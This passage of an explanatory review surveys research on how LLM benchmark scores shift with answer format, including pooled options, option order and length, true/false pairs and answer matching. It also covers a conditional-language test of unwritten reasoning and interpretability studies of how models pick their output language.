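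The loss of lucky guesses explains only part of this drop. If Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.5% of the questions correctly without guessing and picked at random on the rest, it would score 70.4% on separate questions, which matches its actual score, and about 62.5% when picking from the whole pool. That 8-point drop is a third of the actual one.

Eltahir and colleagues used the control with unrelated options to check whether the longer list and having several questions in one prompt hurt the models. All 11 text models did at least as well with the unrelated options as on separate questions. Eltahir and colleagues conclude that the format itself doesn't lower accuracy and that the plausible wrong options cause the drop. But the control also removes each question's own wrong options, which makes the task much easier and could hide a loss of accuracy from handling several questions at once.

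Another experiment kept each question's own distractors and grouped questions from different subjects. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, five models averaged 35.9% on separate questions, 29.3% in ordinary pools and 31.7% in these mixed pools. Mixing subjects recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. Models can easily reject unrelated options, so some of the remaining loss may come from the format itself.

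The models' choices support the same conclusion. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of each model's picks were among the question's own four options. Qwen2.5-7B answered 46.7% of all pooled questions correctly, so it was right on at most about 57% of the picks it made from those four, well below its 70.4% on separate questions. Options borrowed from other questions therefore can't account for all of its loss. "Elimination credit" is best read as everything a model loses through pooling, including the accuracy it had gained from elimination.

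Some pooled questions also have a second right answer. A check by three models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions as having one. Without the affected groups, the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered completely correctly rose from 52.0% to 56.2%.

### Removing answers from the pool

Eltahir and colleagues also deleted two of the five right answers from each QuALITY pool and told the models to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing. A model gives a false answer when it assigns an option to one of those questions. For comparison, they asked the same questions separately, first allowing the models to write "none" as before and then listing "None of these answers is correct" as an option.

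| Model | False answers, pooled | False answers, separate with permission | False answers, separate with printed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% |

Differences in knowledge don't explain these results well. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were equally accurate on the questions that still had an answer (about 75%), but Flash-Lite gave false answers two and a half times as often. Harder questions did make the problem worse for the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose rate of false answers rose to 38% on GPQA.

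Every model did better when "none" was printed as an option than when the model was only permitted to write it. Other experiments found that models avoid printed "none" options, but both findings can hold because a model may prefer a plausible distractor to a printed "none" and still find the printed option easier to choose than a reply that isn't on the list. Qwen3-8B almost never wrote "none" when permitted to, but it chose "none" more than half the time when the option had a letter. This suggests that the habit of answering with a listed letter causes many of the false answers.

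The printed option also led 10 of the 11 models to decline more of the questions that did have an answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of such mistakes rose from 14.4% in the pool to 27.0%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0% to 18.9%. Kim and Jung's experiment could not detect such mistakes.

### What reasoning might change

Eltahir and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could and ran the GPT-OSS models at the lowest reasoning setting, so their results are little evidence of how the same models would do if they reasoned first. Reasoning could make a large difference, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Kim and Jung's study.

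Reasoning might reduce a model's need for elimination, because the model can work out an answer before it compares the options, but it also gives the model more room to study them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on questions with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gain was larger for reasoning models. Some of the gap may come from strict marking of the written answers, which a program had to match to the correct ones.

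Raman and colleagues examined cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. They found that the model had worked out an answer and then chosen the nearest option in only about 23% of these cases.

With the question hidden, reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than the others. That lead shrank to 5.3 points when a "none" option replaced the right answer on a quarter of the items and a distractor on the rest. The reasoning models picked "none" 55.8% of the time, more than twice as often as it was correct, and in their written reasoning they often treated the item as a trick question. When DeepSeek-R1-70B could see the question, it picked "none" on 58% of the items where that was correct and on only 6% of the others.

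## Changing the order, length and type of the options

Deleting or replacing the correct answer gives a model more to work out. Other changes keep the question and its correct answer and alter only the length of the options, their order, or whether the model picks from a list or judges statements one at a time. Accuracy still shifts, sometimes by more than 20 points, although none of these changes should affect a model that knows the answer.

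### Longer options

In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen either the right option or one wrong option in MMLU questions, without adding anything that would help answer the question. In their example, which asks for the capital of France, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They call their set of changes the Generalization Stress Test. The EMNLP 2025 version of the paper is titled *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types, and Irrelevant Noun Replacements*.

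| Model | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

All the models chose the longer option more often, and the small models shifted the most. The smallest model's score fell 24 points from the original, to 36, while GPT-4o's fell only two. The abstract gives the smallest model's drop as "from 89 to 36", but those are its scores on the two altered versions.

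GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it rewrote the options, so its rewrites may have contained hints. The researchers checked 100 rewritten examples by hand and found a problem in only one. Hints in the right option also couldn't explain why accuracy fell when a wrong option was longer.

When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all the wrong options, the models tended to pick the right one, which was now the shortest. So the models don't simply prefer long options. They may be drawn to whichever option looks different from the rest.

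Changing irrelevant details can also lower accuracy on questions that aren't multiple choice. The researchers replaced nouns that had no bearing on the answer, such as people's names, in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 79.5%.

### Judging statements as true or false

Zhao and colleagues made the true/false form by turning each question into two statements, one with the right option and one with a wrong option chosen at random. For the question about the atmosphere, a model might have to judge a statement with "nitrogen" and a statement with "oxygen" separately. It gets credit only if it calls the first true and the second false.

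| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU, true/false pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 30.3% |

GPT-4o lost 25 points, and Qwen2.5 72B, which had almost the same multiple-choice score, lost 15. The paper also lists 56.8% for GPT-4o in a column headed "Both", which it doesn't define. If this is the share of questions the model got right in both formats, the model got about 28% right only as multiple choice and less than 3% right only as true/false pairs.

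Part of the fall comes from the scoring rule, because a mistake on either statement loses the whole question. If GPT-4o's errors on the two statements were independent, a score of 59.5% would mean it judged about 77% of individual statements correctly, because 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.59. The rule doesn't make guessing harder, since a random guess is right 25% of the time on a four-option question, and two random true/false judgements are both right with probability 1/2 × 1/2, which is also 25%.

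The rule also lowers the score of a model that relies on comparing options. Suppose a model can recognize oxygen, carbon dioxide and argon as wrong answers but can't tell whether nitrogen is right. It will always get the multiple-choice question right by elimination. In the true/false form, it can reject the wrong statement but has to guess about nitrogen, so it succeeds only half the time.

GPT-4o seems to have some of this trouble. In the experiment on picking the least wrong option, it rejected wrong options shown alone much less reliably than it accepted right ones. If its errors there were independent, it would judge both statements in a pair correctly about 69% of the time.

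Scoring each true/false statement separately can produce higher accuracy than multiple choice. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, scored 62.6% on single true/false statements and 47.7% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. But random guessing gives 50% on single statements and no more than about 25% on the multiple-choice questions, so the model did better relative to chance on multiple choice.

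Zhao and colleagues tested only models that don't reason at length before answering, so their results apply to the models of 2024. Reasoning models might judge single statements better.

### Moving the options around

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which changing only the order of the options changed whether Phi-3-mini, a small model, answered correctly. The question is which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The researchers rotated the options so that each came first once, and the model answered A all four times. It was right only when A was "heat".

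In those three orders, "heat" still got 32% to 44% of the probability and the option at A got the rest, so position determined which of the two the model chose. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports something similar for decision models choosing among 20 options. In more than 90% of the cases where a new order changed the answer, at least one of the two answers was among the three options the model rated highest when it judged each option alone. Answers also changed more often as the number of options grew.

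The flip rate measures how common this is. Hanna and Feng define it as the share of questions on which a model doesn't choose the same option in every rotation. They compare the content of the chosen option, so a model that follows "heat" from A to B hasn't flipped. These are their results for models that gave only a letter:

| Model | MMLU accuracy, original order | MMLU accuracy, majority vote | MMLU flip rate | ARC flip rate |
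|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 82.1% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.2% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 61.9% | 54.7% | 29.9% |

Majority voting means asking each question once per rotation of the options and taking the most common choice. This takes four requests instead of one and raises accuracy by at most three points. A fifth to a half of the answers on MMLU depended on the order of the options, but the original order sometimes helped a model and sometimes hurt it, so the effects largely canceled out in the total score.

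Flip rates from different papers are hard to compare. A question has more chances to flip over four rotations than over the two orders used in *Consider, Then Choose*. Some flips may not be caused by the change in order, because commercial services can give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero.

A model can have a high flip rate without favoring a particular letter. Hanna and Feng measured favoritism separately, as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the positions of the right answer. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, this standard deviation fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, so the model did almost equally well wherever the right answer was, but its flip rate only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%. Reasoning reduced GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate from 20% to 13%, but did not reduce Qwen2.5-7B's.

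### Order compared with wording and spelling

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared reordering with other changes on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question and type of change, they calculated

consistency = (number of times the model gave its most common answer) / (number of versions)

A model that gives the same answer to three of four versions has a consistency of 0.75. These are the averages on questions with a fixed right answer, from MMLU, ARC and a test of cultural knowledge:

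| Change | Mean consistency |
|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 |
| Labels (numbers or symbols for A to D) | 0.827 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 |

By this measure, reordering the options matters far more than rewording the instruction or adding typing errors. But a consistency of 0.485 is suspiciously low. In Hanna and Feng's experiment, a question has a consistency of 1 if its answer never flips, and at least 0.25 if it does, because at worst all four answers differ. Even Llama-3.1-8B, with its flip rate of 54.7%, must therefore have averaged at least 0.59.

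The models and the orders were different, which may explain the gap. Or Kamal and colleagues may have compared the answer letters instead of the options they stood for. A model that always picks the right option would then look inconsistent, because shuffling changes which letter is right. They describe converting substitute labels back to A to D, but don't mention matching the letters to the original options after shuffling. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how large the order effect is.

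The high score for paraphrasing is also limited in scope, because these paraphrases changed only the instruction. When Navarro Carranza reworded the ARC questions themselves in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models fell.

### Perfectly stable and often wrong

Hiding the options from a model stops their order from affecting its answer. Hanna and Feng had models answer each question without seeing the options, then used a program to find the option that matched. The program first tried an exact match, then checked whether one text contained the other, and finally compared the two using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Neither the answering nor the matching depends on the order of the options, so the flip rate is zero by design.

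But accuracy on MMLU was only 37.4% to 46.7%. The program found no match for 155 to 230 of the 1,140 questions, depending on the model, and these counted as wrong. Without them, accuracy would still have been only 45% to 56%.

To find out why, the researchers also varied whether the model saw the options and whether the program or the model itself did the matching:

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini, flip rate | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, flip rate |
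|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a letter | 81.8% | 20.3% | 59.1% | 54.7% |
| Options hidden, program matches | 46.7% | 0% | 37.4% | 0% |
| Options hidden, model matches | 81.6% | 12.6% | 59.4% | 49.4% |
| Options visible, program matches | 83.4% | 16.9% | 59.0% | 51.6% |

When the model did the matching, accuracy returned to normal, even though it had written its answer without seeing the options. The low scores therefore came mostly from the program's failure to link freely worded answers to the right options. But the flips also returned, because the model saw the options in order during matching. Hanna and Feng reused the same written answer for every rotation, so all of these flips happened during matching. Llama-3.1-8B linked its own unchanged answer to different options on almost half of the questions.

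They also tried showing the model each option alone and asking for a score from 0 to 100. The option with the highest score was taken as the answer, so the order of the options couldn't affect the scores. This worked about as well as choosing a letter for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it lowered accuracy by seven points for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Llama-3.1-8B. Options often tied for the highest score, and on 5% to 21% of MMLU questions, how the program broke the tie decided whether the answer was correct. The method also fails on options such as "all of the above", which make no sense alone. On the 78 questions with such an option, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when the models chose a letter.

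### Replacing the letters with dashes

The ABCD protocol keeps the options visible but removes their letters. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe four steps:

1. Put the same dash in front of every option instead of A, B, C and D.
2. Ask the model to reason and then repeat its chosen option word for word.
3. Use a program to extract this final answer from the reply.
4. Use a small embedding model to compare the answer with each option, and count the closest one as the model's choice.

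To test ABCD, researchers put the right answer in each position in turn and calculated how much a model's accuracy varied between these versions. Across 13 open models and five benchmarks, the variance with ABCD was on average a third of the variance with letters. The ratio was 0.11 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 0.49 on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it was 0.99, so there was almost no improvement.

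Part of the gain comes from the solved examples in the prompts rather than the order of the options. On every benchmark except GPQA, the researchers moved the right answers in the examples to the same position as the right answer in the question, so a model could score well by copying that position. They demonstrated this with questions made of random words, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4% with letters and 54.0% with ABCD. The examples stayed fixed on GPQA, so its ratio of 0.49 is the best measure of what ABCD does about order alone. The variance there fell for only 9 of the 13 models.

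The extra computing time was about 3%, measured on one model and one benchmark. Nowak and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, and averaged over the 13 models it was about 1 point on GPQA and 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro. GPT-OSS-20B lost much more, falling from 45.6% to 36.7% on GPQA and from 54.8% to 42.8% on MMLU-Pro. The model may have earned some of the lost MMLU-Pro points by copying, but this can't explain the loss on GPQA.

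Hanna and Feng's results also suggest that having models write out the option does little by itself to reduce the effect of order. When their models did this with the letters still on the list, flip rates fell by only two to seven points. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol exposes position bias but doesn't correct it.

### Grading free answers against a reference

Another remedy is to remove the list of options. The model answers the question in its own words, and a second model compares the reply with the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues recommend this method, which is called answer matching. According to Hanna and Feng, Chandak's team found that answer matching agrees with human graders better than ordinary multiple-choice scoring does.

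The grader only has to decide whether a reply means the same as one known answer, whereas the earlier program had to find the closest option. The model being tested sees no options, so their order, length and labels can't influence it. In the version used by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the reply, and the majority decides. The automatic verdicts matched human judgments on 95.3% of a sample of 200 replies.

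This takes three extra model calls per answer and works only for questions that make sense without options. Liu and colleagues used four models to screen questions from six benchmarks, and kept only the questions that at least three models classified as suitable.

Free answers are also harder to get right. GLM4-9B scored 26.6% on them, compared with 47.7% on multiple choice. Without a list, a model can no longer guess among four options or eliminate the bad ones. The two kinds of score therefore aren't interchangeable, but the lower score doesn't mean that free answers are a less accurate measurement.

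### Training on several formats

Liu and colleagues also tried to make models less sensitive to format. They used language models to rewrite 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false statements, sentences with a blank to fill in, and open questions. Each question had three differently worded versions in each format, and a model had to get at least two right to pass that format. The researchers kept all versions of a question together when they split the material into training and test sets.

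They then counted how many test questions a model passed in at least one format and how many it passed in all four, a strict standard much like ReAcc in the medical study. These are the results for GLM4-9B:

| Training | Amount of training data | Passed at least one format | Passed all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in four formats, the rest multiple choice | 1.9 | 90.2% | 17.8% |
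| All questions in four formats | 4.0 | 92.2% | 19.6% |

An amount of 1 would mean that every training question appeared only in its multiple-choice form. For the third row, the researchers chose the 30% of questions on which the untrained model's results differed most between formats.

The important comparison is between the second and third rows, which used the same amount of training. More multiple-choice practice raised the multiple-choice score but not the number of questions passed in all four formats, while training on mixed formats raised that number by almost half. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The share of questions it passed in all four formats rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with full training in four formats, but only to 6.8% with multiple choice alone.

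The share of questions passed in at least one format is generous, since a model can pass a true/false item by guessing. The share passed in all four formats can't exceed the score on the hardest one, filling in the blank. GLM4-9B's score on that format rose from 24.8% to 32.5% with full training. Faulty rewrites may also lower the share passed in all four, since human checkers judged that only 91.7% of a sample of rewrites kept the original answer.

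A larger model, GLM4-32B, did better even without this training. It passed 26.0% of the questions in all four formats before training and 31.1% after. The training also helped little on other material. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult tasks, full training raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple-choice tasks, 1.2 on open ones and 0.1 on true/false ones. The training may therefore have taught the model to handle this set of rewritten questions more than to use its knowledge in any format.

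## Rules that make the reply's language depend on a hidden answer

In all the formats described so far, the model states its answer as a letter, a true/false judgement or a piece of text. Under a conditional language rule, the model has to work out the answer to a question it isn't directly asked, and it can show that answer only through the language of its reply.

Hagendorff and Fabi published a large test of this kind in April 2025. They wanted to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, because people can't read such reasoning. But answering correctly also requires the model to go against one of its strongest tendencies, replying in the language of the prompt, so the scores are hard to interpret.

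### One item, step by step

An arithmetic item might look like this:

> If 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, respond to the task in Polish. If 2 + 5 is greater than 4 + 7, respond to the task in English. Task: name a fruit.

The prompt states the whole rule but not which half of it applies. A model can find that out as follows:

1. Add both pairs of numbers, which gives 11 and 7.
2. Compare the sums. The first is larger, so the first condition holds.
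3. Look up the language that goes with this condition, which is Polish.
4. Name a fruit in Polish, such as "jabłko" (apple).

A model that replies "apple" does the task but gets the item wrong. A few replies, such as "kiwi", would be useless to a tester because the word is the same in both languages.

The item resembles the Stroop test from psychology, in which people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the color of the ink. People read the word automatically, which interferes with naming the color. Here the habit is answering English with English. But a model's errors are harder to interpret. A person taking the Stroop test can see that the ink is blue, so a wrong answer must come from the habit of reading. A model that replies "apple" may have answered in English out of habit, or it may have got the comparison wrong.

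The idea of answering through the choice of language comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, an earlier benchmark of what models know about themselves. In one of its tasks, the right language depends on which model is replying, so a model has to identify itself to choose correctly. Hagendorff and Fabi kept the language rule but replaced the identity question with reasoning problems.

### Scores of 18 models

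The 4,000 items cover eight types of reasoning, and Hagendorff and Fabi gave them to 18 models. In every item of the main test, the prompt is in English and the correct language is a different one. These are four of the scores:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | about 75% |
| Grok-2 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% |

GPT-4.5 did best. A model that ignored the condition and picked one of the two languages at random would score 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than that. Llama 4 Scout scored far lower, so something biased it away from the correct language, probably a tendency to answer in English.

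The ten-token limit on replies keeps a model from writing out its reasoning, but the model can still do more than one computation because it runs its whole network once for each token it writes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) makes this point about its own short limits. The extra runs matter little in the language test, since the first word usually shows which language the reply is in, and the model must have evaluated the condition by then. Chat systems also insert a few formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply, which may allow the model slightly more computation.

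Hagendorff and Fabi left out reasoning models. Such a model could write "11 is greater than 7, so Polish" before replying, so its reasoning would no longer be hidden. They also argue that training teaches these models to avoid large unwritten steps and to spread their reasoning over many tokens.

### The reversed control

Hagendorff and Fabi also ran a control in which English was the correct language. The models averaged 86.5%. They evidently followed the rule much better when it agreed with their habit, but this high score is poor evidence that they worked out the conditions, because a model can do well on the control without reading them:

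| What the model does | Main test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Always replies in English | 0% | 100% |
| Always replies in the other language | 100% | 0% |
| Picks a language at random | 50% | 50% |
| Works out every condition and obeys the rule | 100% | 100% |

The first three models have equally little knowledge of the conditions, but either test alone could make one of them look excellent, so a tester needs both scores for the same model.

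Suppose that a model works out the condition on a share *k* of the items and obeys the rule there. On the rest it has no idea, and replies in English with probability *e*. Its expected scores are

main = *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *e*)

control = *k* + (1 − *k*)*e*

When the two are added, *e* drops out and the sum is 1 + *k*. So

*k* = main + control − 1

Applied to a main score of 75%, like GPT-4.5's, the formula gives very different results depending on the control score, which is hypothetical here:

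| Control score | Conditions worked out (*k*) | English replies on the rest (*e*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 86.5% | 61.5% | 65% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |

In the text of their paper, Hagendorff and Fabi give only the average control score across all 18 models, 86.5%, so nobody can fill in the right row for GPT-4.5. Every model could have scored about 86.5%, or 13 could have scored 100% and five about 51%.

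Some benchmarks give credit for a pair of items only when a model gets both right. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this "both-correct" accuracy, for which chance is 25%. If a language test paired each item with its reversed version and scored them this way, a model that always replied in English would score 0%.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), 29 models had overall accuracies of 20.2% to 81.8%, but only nine beat chance on a stricter measure, the floor score. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, had a floor score of 67.5%.

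The order of the two conditions also needs checking. *Video-IFBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions about videos, moved the correct branch of a conditional instruction to different positions, and most models did best when that branch came first. If the Polish branch always came first in the language test, a preference for the first branch would raise scores on the main test and lower them on the control.

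### Failed reasoning or habit

Even a complete set of scores would leave one question open. The formula assumes that a model which has worked out the condition also obeys the rule. A model might instead work out that the answer is Polish and then reply in English anyway. Here are two imaginary models that both end up with Llama 4 Scout's score on the main test:

| | Conditions worked out | What goes wrong | Main test | Control |
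|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11.5% | Replies in English whenever it doesn't know | 11.5% | 100% |
| Model B | 100% | Replies in English on 88.5% of the items where it should not | 11.5% | 100% |

Model A can hardly reason without writing, while Model B can do so perfectly but can't override its habit. No comparison of results from the two tests can distinguish the two models. Experiments with deleted answers have the same ambiguity.

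Three simple additions would improve the test. A tester could ask about the condition directly, as in "Is 4 + 7 greater than 2 + 5? Answer yes or no", which Model B would pass and Model A would often fail. A second version would drop the condition and tell the model to reply in Polish, to measure how often it disobeys when there is nothing to work out. A third would use two foreign languages, such as Polish and Italian. English would then always be wrong, so testers could distinguish a lapse into English from picking the wrong branch.

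### Harder sums and shortcuts

A correct reply doesn't prove that a model followed the steps above either. In the example, 4 is greater than 2 and 7 is greater than 5, so a model can identify the first sum as larger without adding anything. Comparing only the last number in each sum would also work.

Hagendorff and Fabi therefore ran a further series of arithmetic items with progressively harder calculations. They conclude from this series and the control that models do reason internally, but that shortcuts may explain some of the results under certain conditions.

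Larger numbers alone don't rule out shortcuts. The first digits are enough to show that 480 + 710 is more than 210 + 520. Comparing 48 × 3 with 29 × 5 is a better test, because the products, 144 and 145, are too close for a rough estimate to separate. A model that does well when the results are far apart but falls to chance when they are close is probably estimating, while one that does well in both cases has probably calculated.

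Other research also suggests that unwritten reasoning works mainly on easy problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) checked whether reasoning models had the right answer before their written reasoning reached it. They often did on school mathematics problems, mostly without having stated the answer in the visible text, but they rarely did on competition mathematics. The effect was much stronger in English and other languages with plenty of training data.

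So a low score on the language test could mean that the condition was too hard to work out without writing. This explanation fits some models better than others. Any recent model that answers in the ordinary way can easily compare 4 + 7 with 2 + 5, and difficulty alone would push a model's score toward 50%, not toward Llama 4 Scout's 11.5%.

### The effect of the format

Hagendorff and Fabi set out to measure unwritten reasoning, so their main comparison isn't between an ordinary question and the same question in the language format. Comparing their main test with the control still provides some evidence about format. Both require a model to decide whether a condition holds and choose the reply's language accordingly, and the important difference is whether English is the correct choice.

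The published figures allow an estimate of the gap. GPT-4.5 scored highest on the main test, at about 75%, and three other models scored 67.2%, 54.2% and 11.5%. Even if the remaining 14 had all matched GPT-4.5, the average of all 18 would have been only about 70%. If the same models took the control, they scored at least 16 points higher there on average. The true gap is probably larger, because some of the 14 probably scored below GPT-4.5.

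A model's score thus depends heavily on whether the correct response is one it tends to give anyway. This also applies to "None of the other answers", which models avoid even when there is reason to choose it, and to altered puzzles, where a model may give a famous answer instead of the correct one. The language test may partly rank models by how readily they switch from English, so we can't safely conclude that GPT-4.5 reasons internally more than six times as well as Llama 4 Scout.

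### How a model carries out an if-then rule

Researchers can look inside open models to see where such a rule might fail. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, which is the model's state at that token. In activation patching, researchers copy the state at a single layer from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. If it does, the copied state contained information that affects the output.

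Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, used this method on the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They gave the model eight worked examples and then a new number. They wanted to separate two things that normally go together, whether the condition holds and which word is the answer, so they used four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Rule for numbers above 5 | Number | Condition | Answer |
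|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | dog | 8 | true | dog |
| Different number | dog | 3 | false | cat |
| Swapped rule | cat | 8 | true | cat |
| Swapped rule and different number | cat | 3 | false | dog |

Suppose the researchers copy the state from the third prompt into the base run. If the state carries the condition, the model still answers "dog", because the condition is true in both prompts. If it carries the answer word, the model switches to "cat". If they copy the state from the fourth prompt instead, a state that carries the condition changes the answer to "cat", and one that carries the answer word leaves it as "dog".

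In Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers, the results changed abruptly between layers 22 and 23. In layers 20 to 22, copying from the third prompt never changed the answer and copying from the fourth almost always did, so the state carried the condition. From layer 23 on, the pattern reversed and the state carried the word. The model had first computed the condition at the position of the number, around layers 14 and 15, and then moved the result to the end of the prompt.

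Thavarasa and Sukumar found a similar stage in three models and six languages. Of the 18 combinations, 17 met a strict criterion set in advance. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed it at the layer chosen by their rule but met it at a neighboring stage of the network.

The researchers found no equally general mechanism for the second step, turning the condition into an answer. In each model, they found a direction in the internal state that switched "dog" to "cat" almost perfectly but had practically no effect on "fox" and "owl". In Gemma 3 4B, the direction also worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answers were still "dog" and "cat". The direction therefore seems specific to those words, though the researchers can't rule out a general mechanism that their methods would miss.

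These small models followed the rule correctly on 93% to 100% of the items, so an if-then rule alone is not very hard for them. But the number rule is much easier than the language test because it comes with worked examples, its condition is a single comparison, and the models don't already tend to give either answer. The answers also stayed in Latin script even when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so the experiment doesn't show how a model turns a condition into a choice of language.

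It does suggest a way to tell Model A from Model B. A researcher could give an open model the language items and check whether its middle layers represent the right condition when it replies in English. If they do, the reasoning succeeded and a later step failed. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

### How a model selects its output language

Several studies from 2026 examine how a model's output language is determined. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful run, one layer at a time. They also copied states from unrelated passages to separate effects on the language, which occur with any passage, from effects on the content, which require the right passage.

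In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a copied state could switch the output to English from layers 15 and 16, and an unrelated passage worked just as well as the right one. One layer later, the two came apart. The right passage now improved the translation and the wrong one damaged it. Switches between other languages mostly became possible only around layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in three models:

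| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama, the changes were gradual and the stages overlapped more. Qian and Scherrer conclude that models first form a default signal for English, then form the content, and later determine the reply's actual language.

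English was also the easiest language to switch to. When the successful direction was into English, 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English. A state from an English-to-Chinese run turned a Khmer translation into Chinese in at most 44% of cases, and Norwegian Nynorsk became Swedish in only 12%. The state may have influenced the choice of language even in the failed cases, because the researchers changed only one position at one layer and the model could still get the language from other parts of the prompt.

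Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction that separates a model's states for English sentences from those for Chinese ones. Pushing the state of Qwen 3.5-2B along this direction at layer 18 produced replies to English prompts in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. The method could also turn Chinese replies into English ones, and it worked for English and Spanish, which share a script.

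Removing the direction matters more for the language test because, according to Srivastav, it shifted the replies strongly toward English even though the prompts were Chinese. The share of Chinese characters fell from 89.0% to 17.6% in Qwen's replies and from 93.4% to 26% in those of Llama-3.2-1B. This happened only when Srivastav removed the direction in the last layer. In Qwen, removing it in the early and middle layers had no such effect, possibly because later layers restored the signal. Both models are very small, and their last layers were fragile, since pushing the state there often made the text repetitive.

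The choice of language also seems to depend on a few shared components. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from one position in the text to another. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, ranked the heads of three models by how much each head contributed to continuing a text in French, German, Italian or Spanish. In the model with 8 billion parameters, any two of these languages shared between five and eight of their top ten heads, while random overlap would be close to zero.

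Some models may fall back on a language other than English. When Lasnier and colleagues removed some of these heads, the models became much worse at predicting German text, but the effect on French was not significant in the two larger models. They attribute this to French being a kind of default for these models, which were trained on a large amount of French.

Together, these studies suggest an explanation for failures on the language test. In Gemma 3 4B, the English default appears at layers 15 and 16, the result of a simple condition reaches the end of the prompt at about layers 21 and 22, and the model settles the final language around layer 24. The result of an easy condition would therefore arrive just in time to change the language, but that of a harder one might arrive too late, and the model would reply in English. This is only a hypothesis, because the layer numbers come from two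 experiments with different tasks, and neither used the items of Hagendorff and Fabi.

Another limitation of those items is that their prompts are always in English, so the results don't show whether a model defaults to English or replies in the language of the prompt. In a version with the whole prompt in Polish and English as the other possible reply language, the two habits would lead to replies in different languages.

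### When a user changes language

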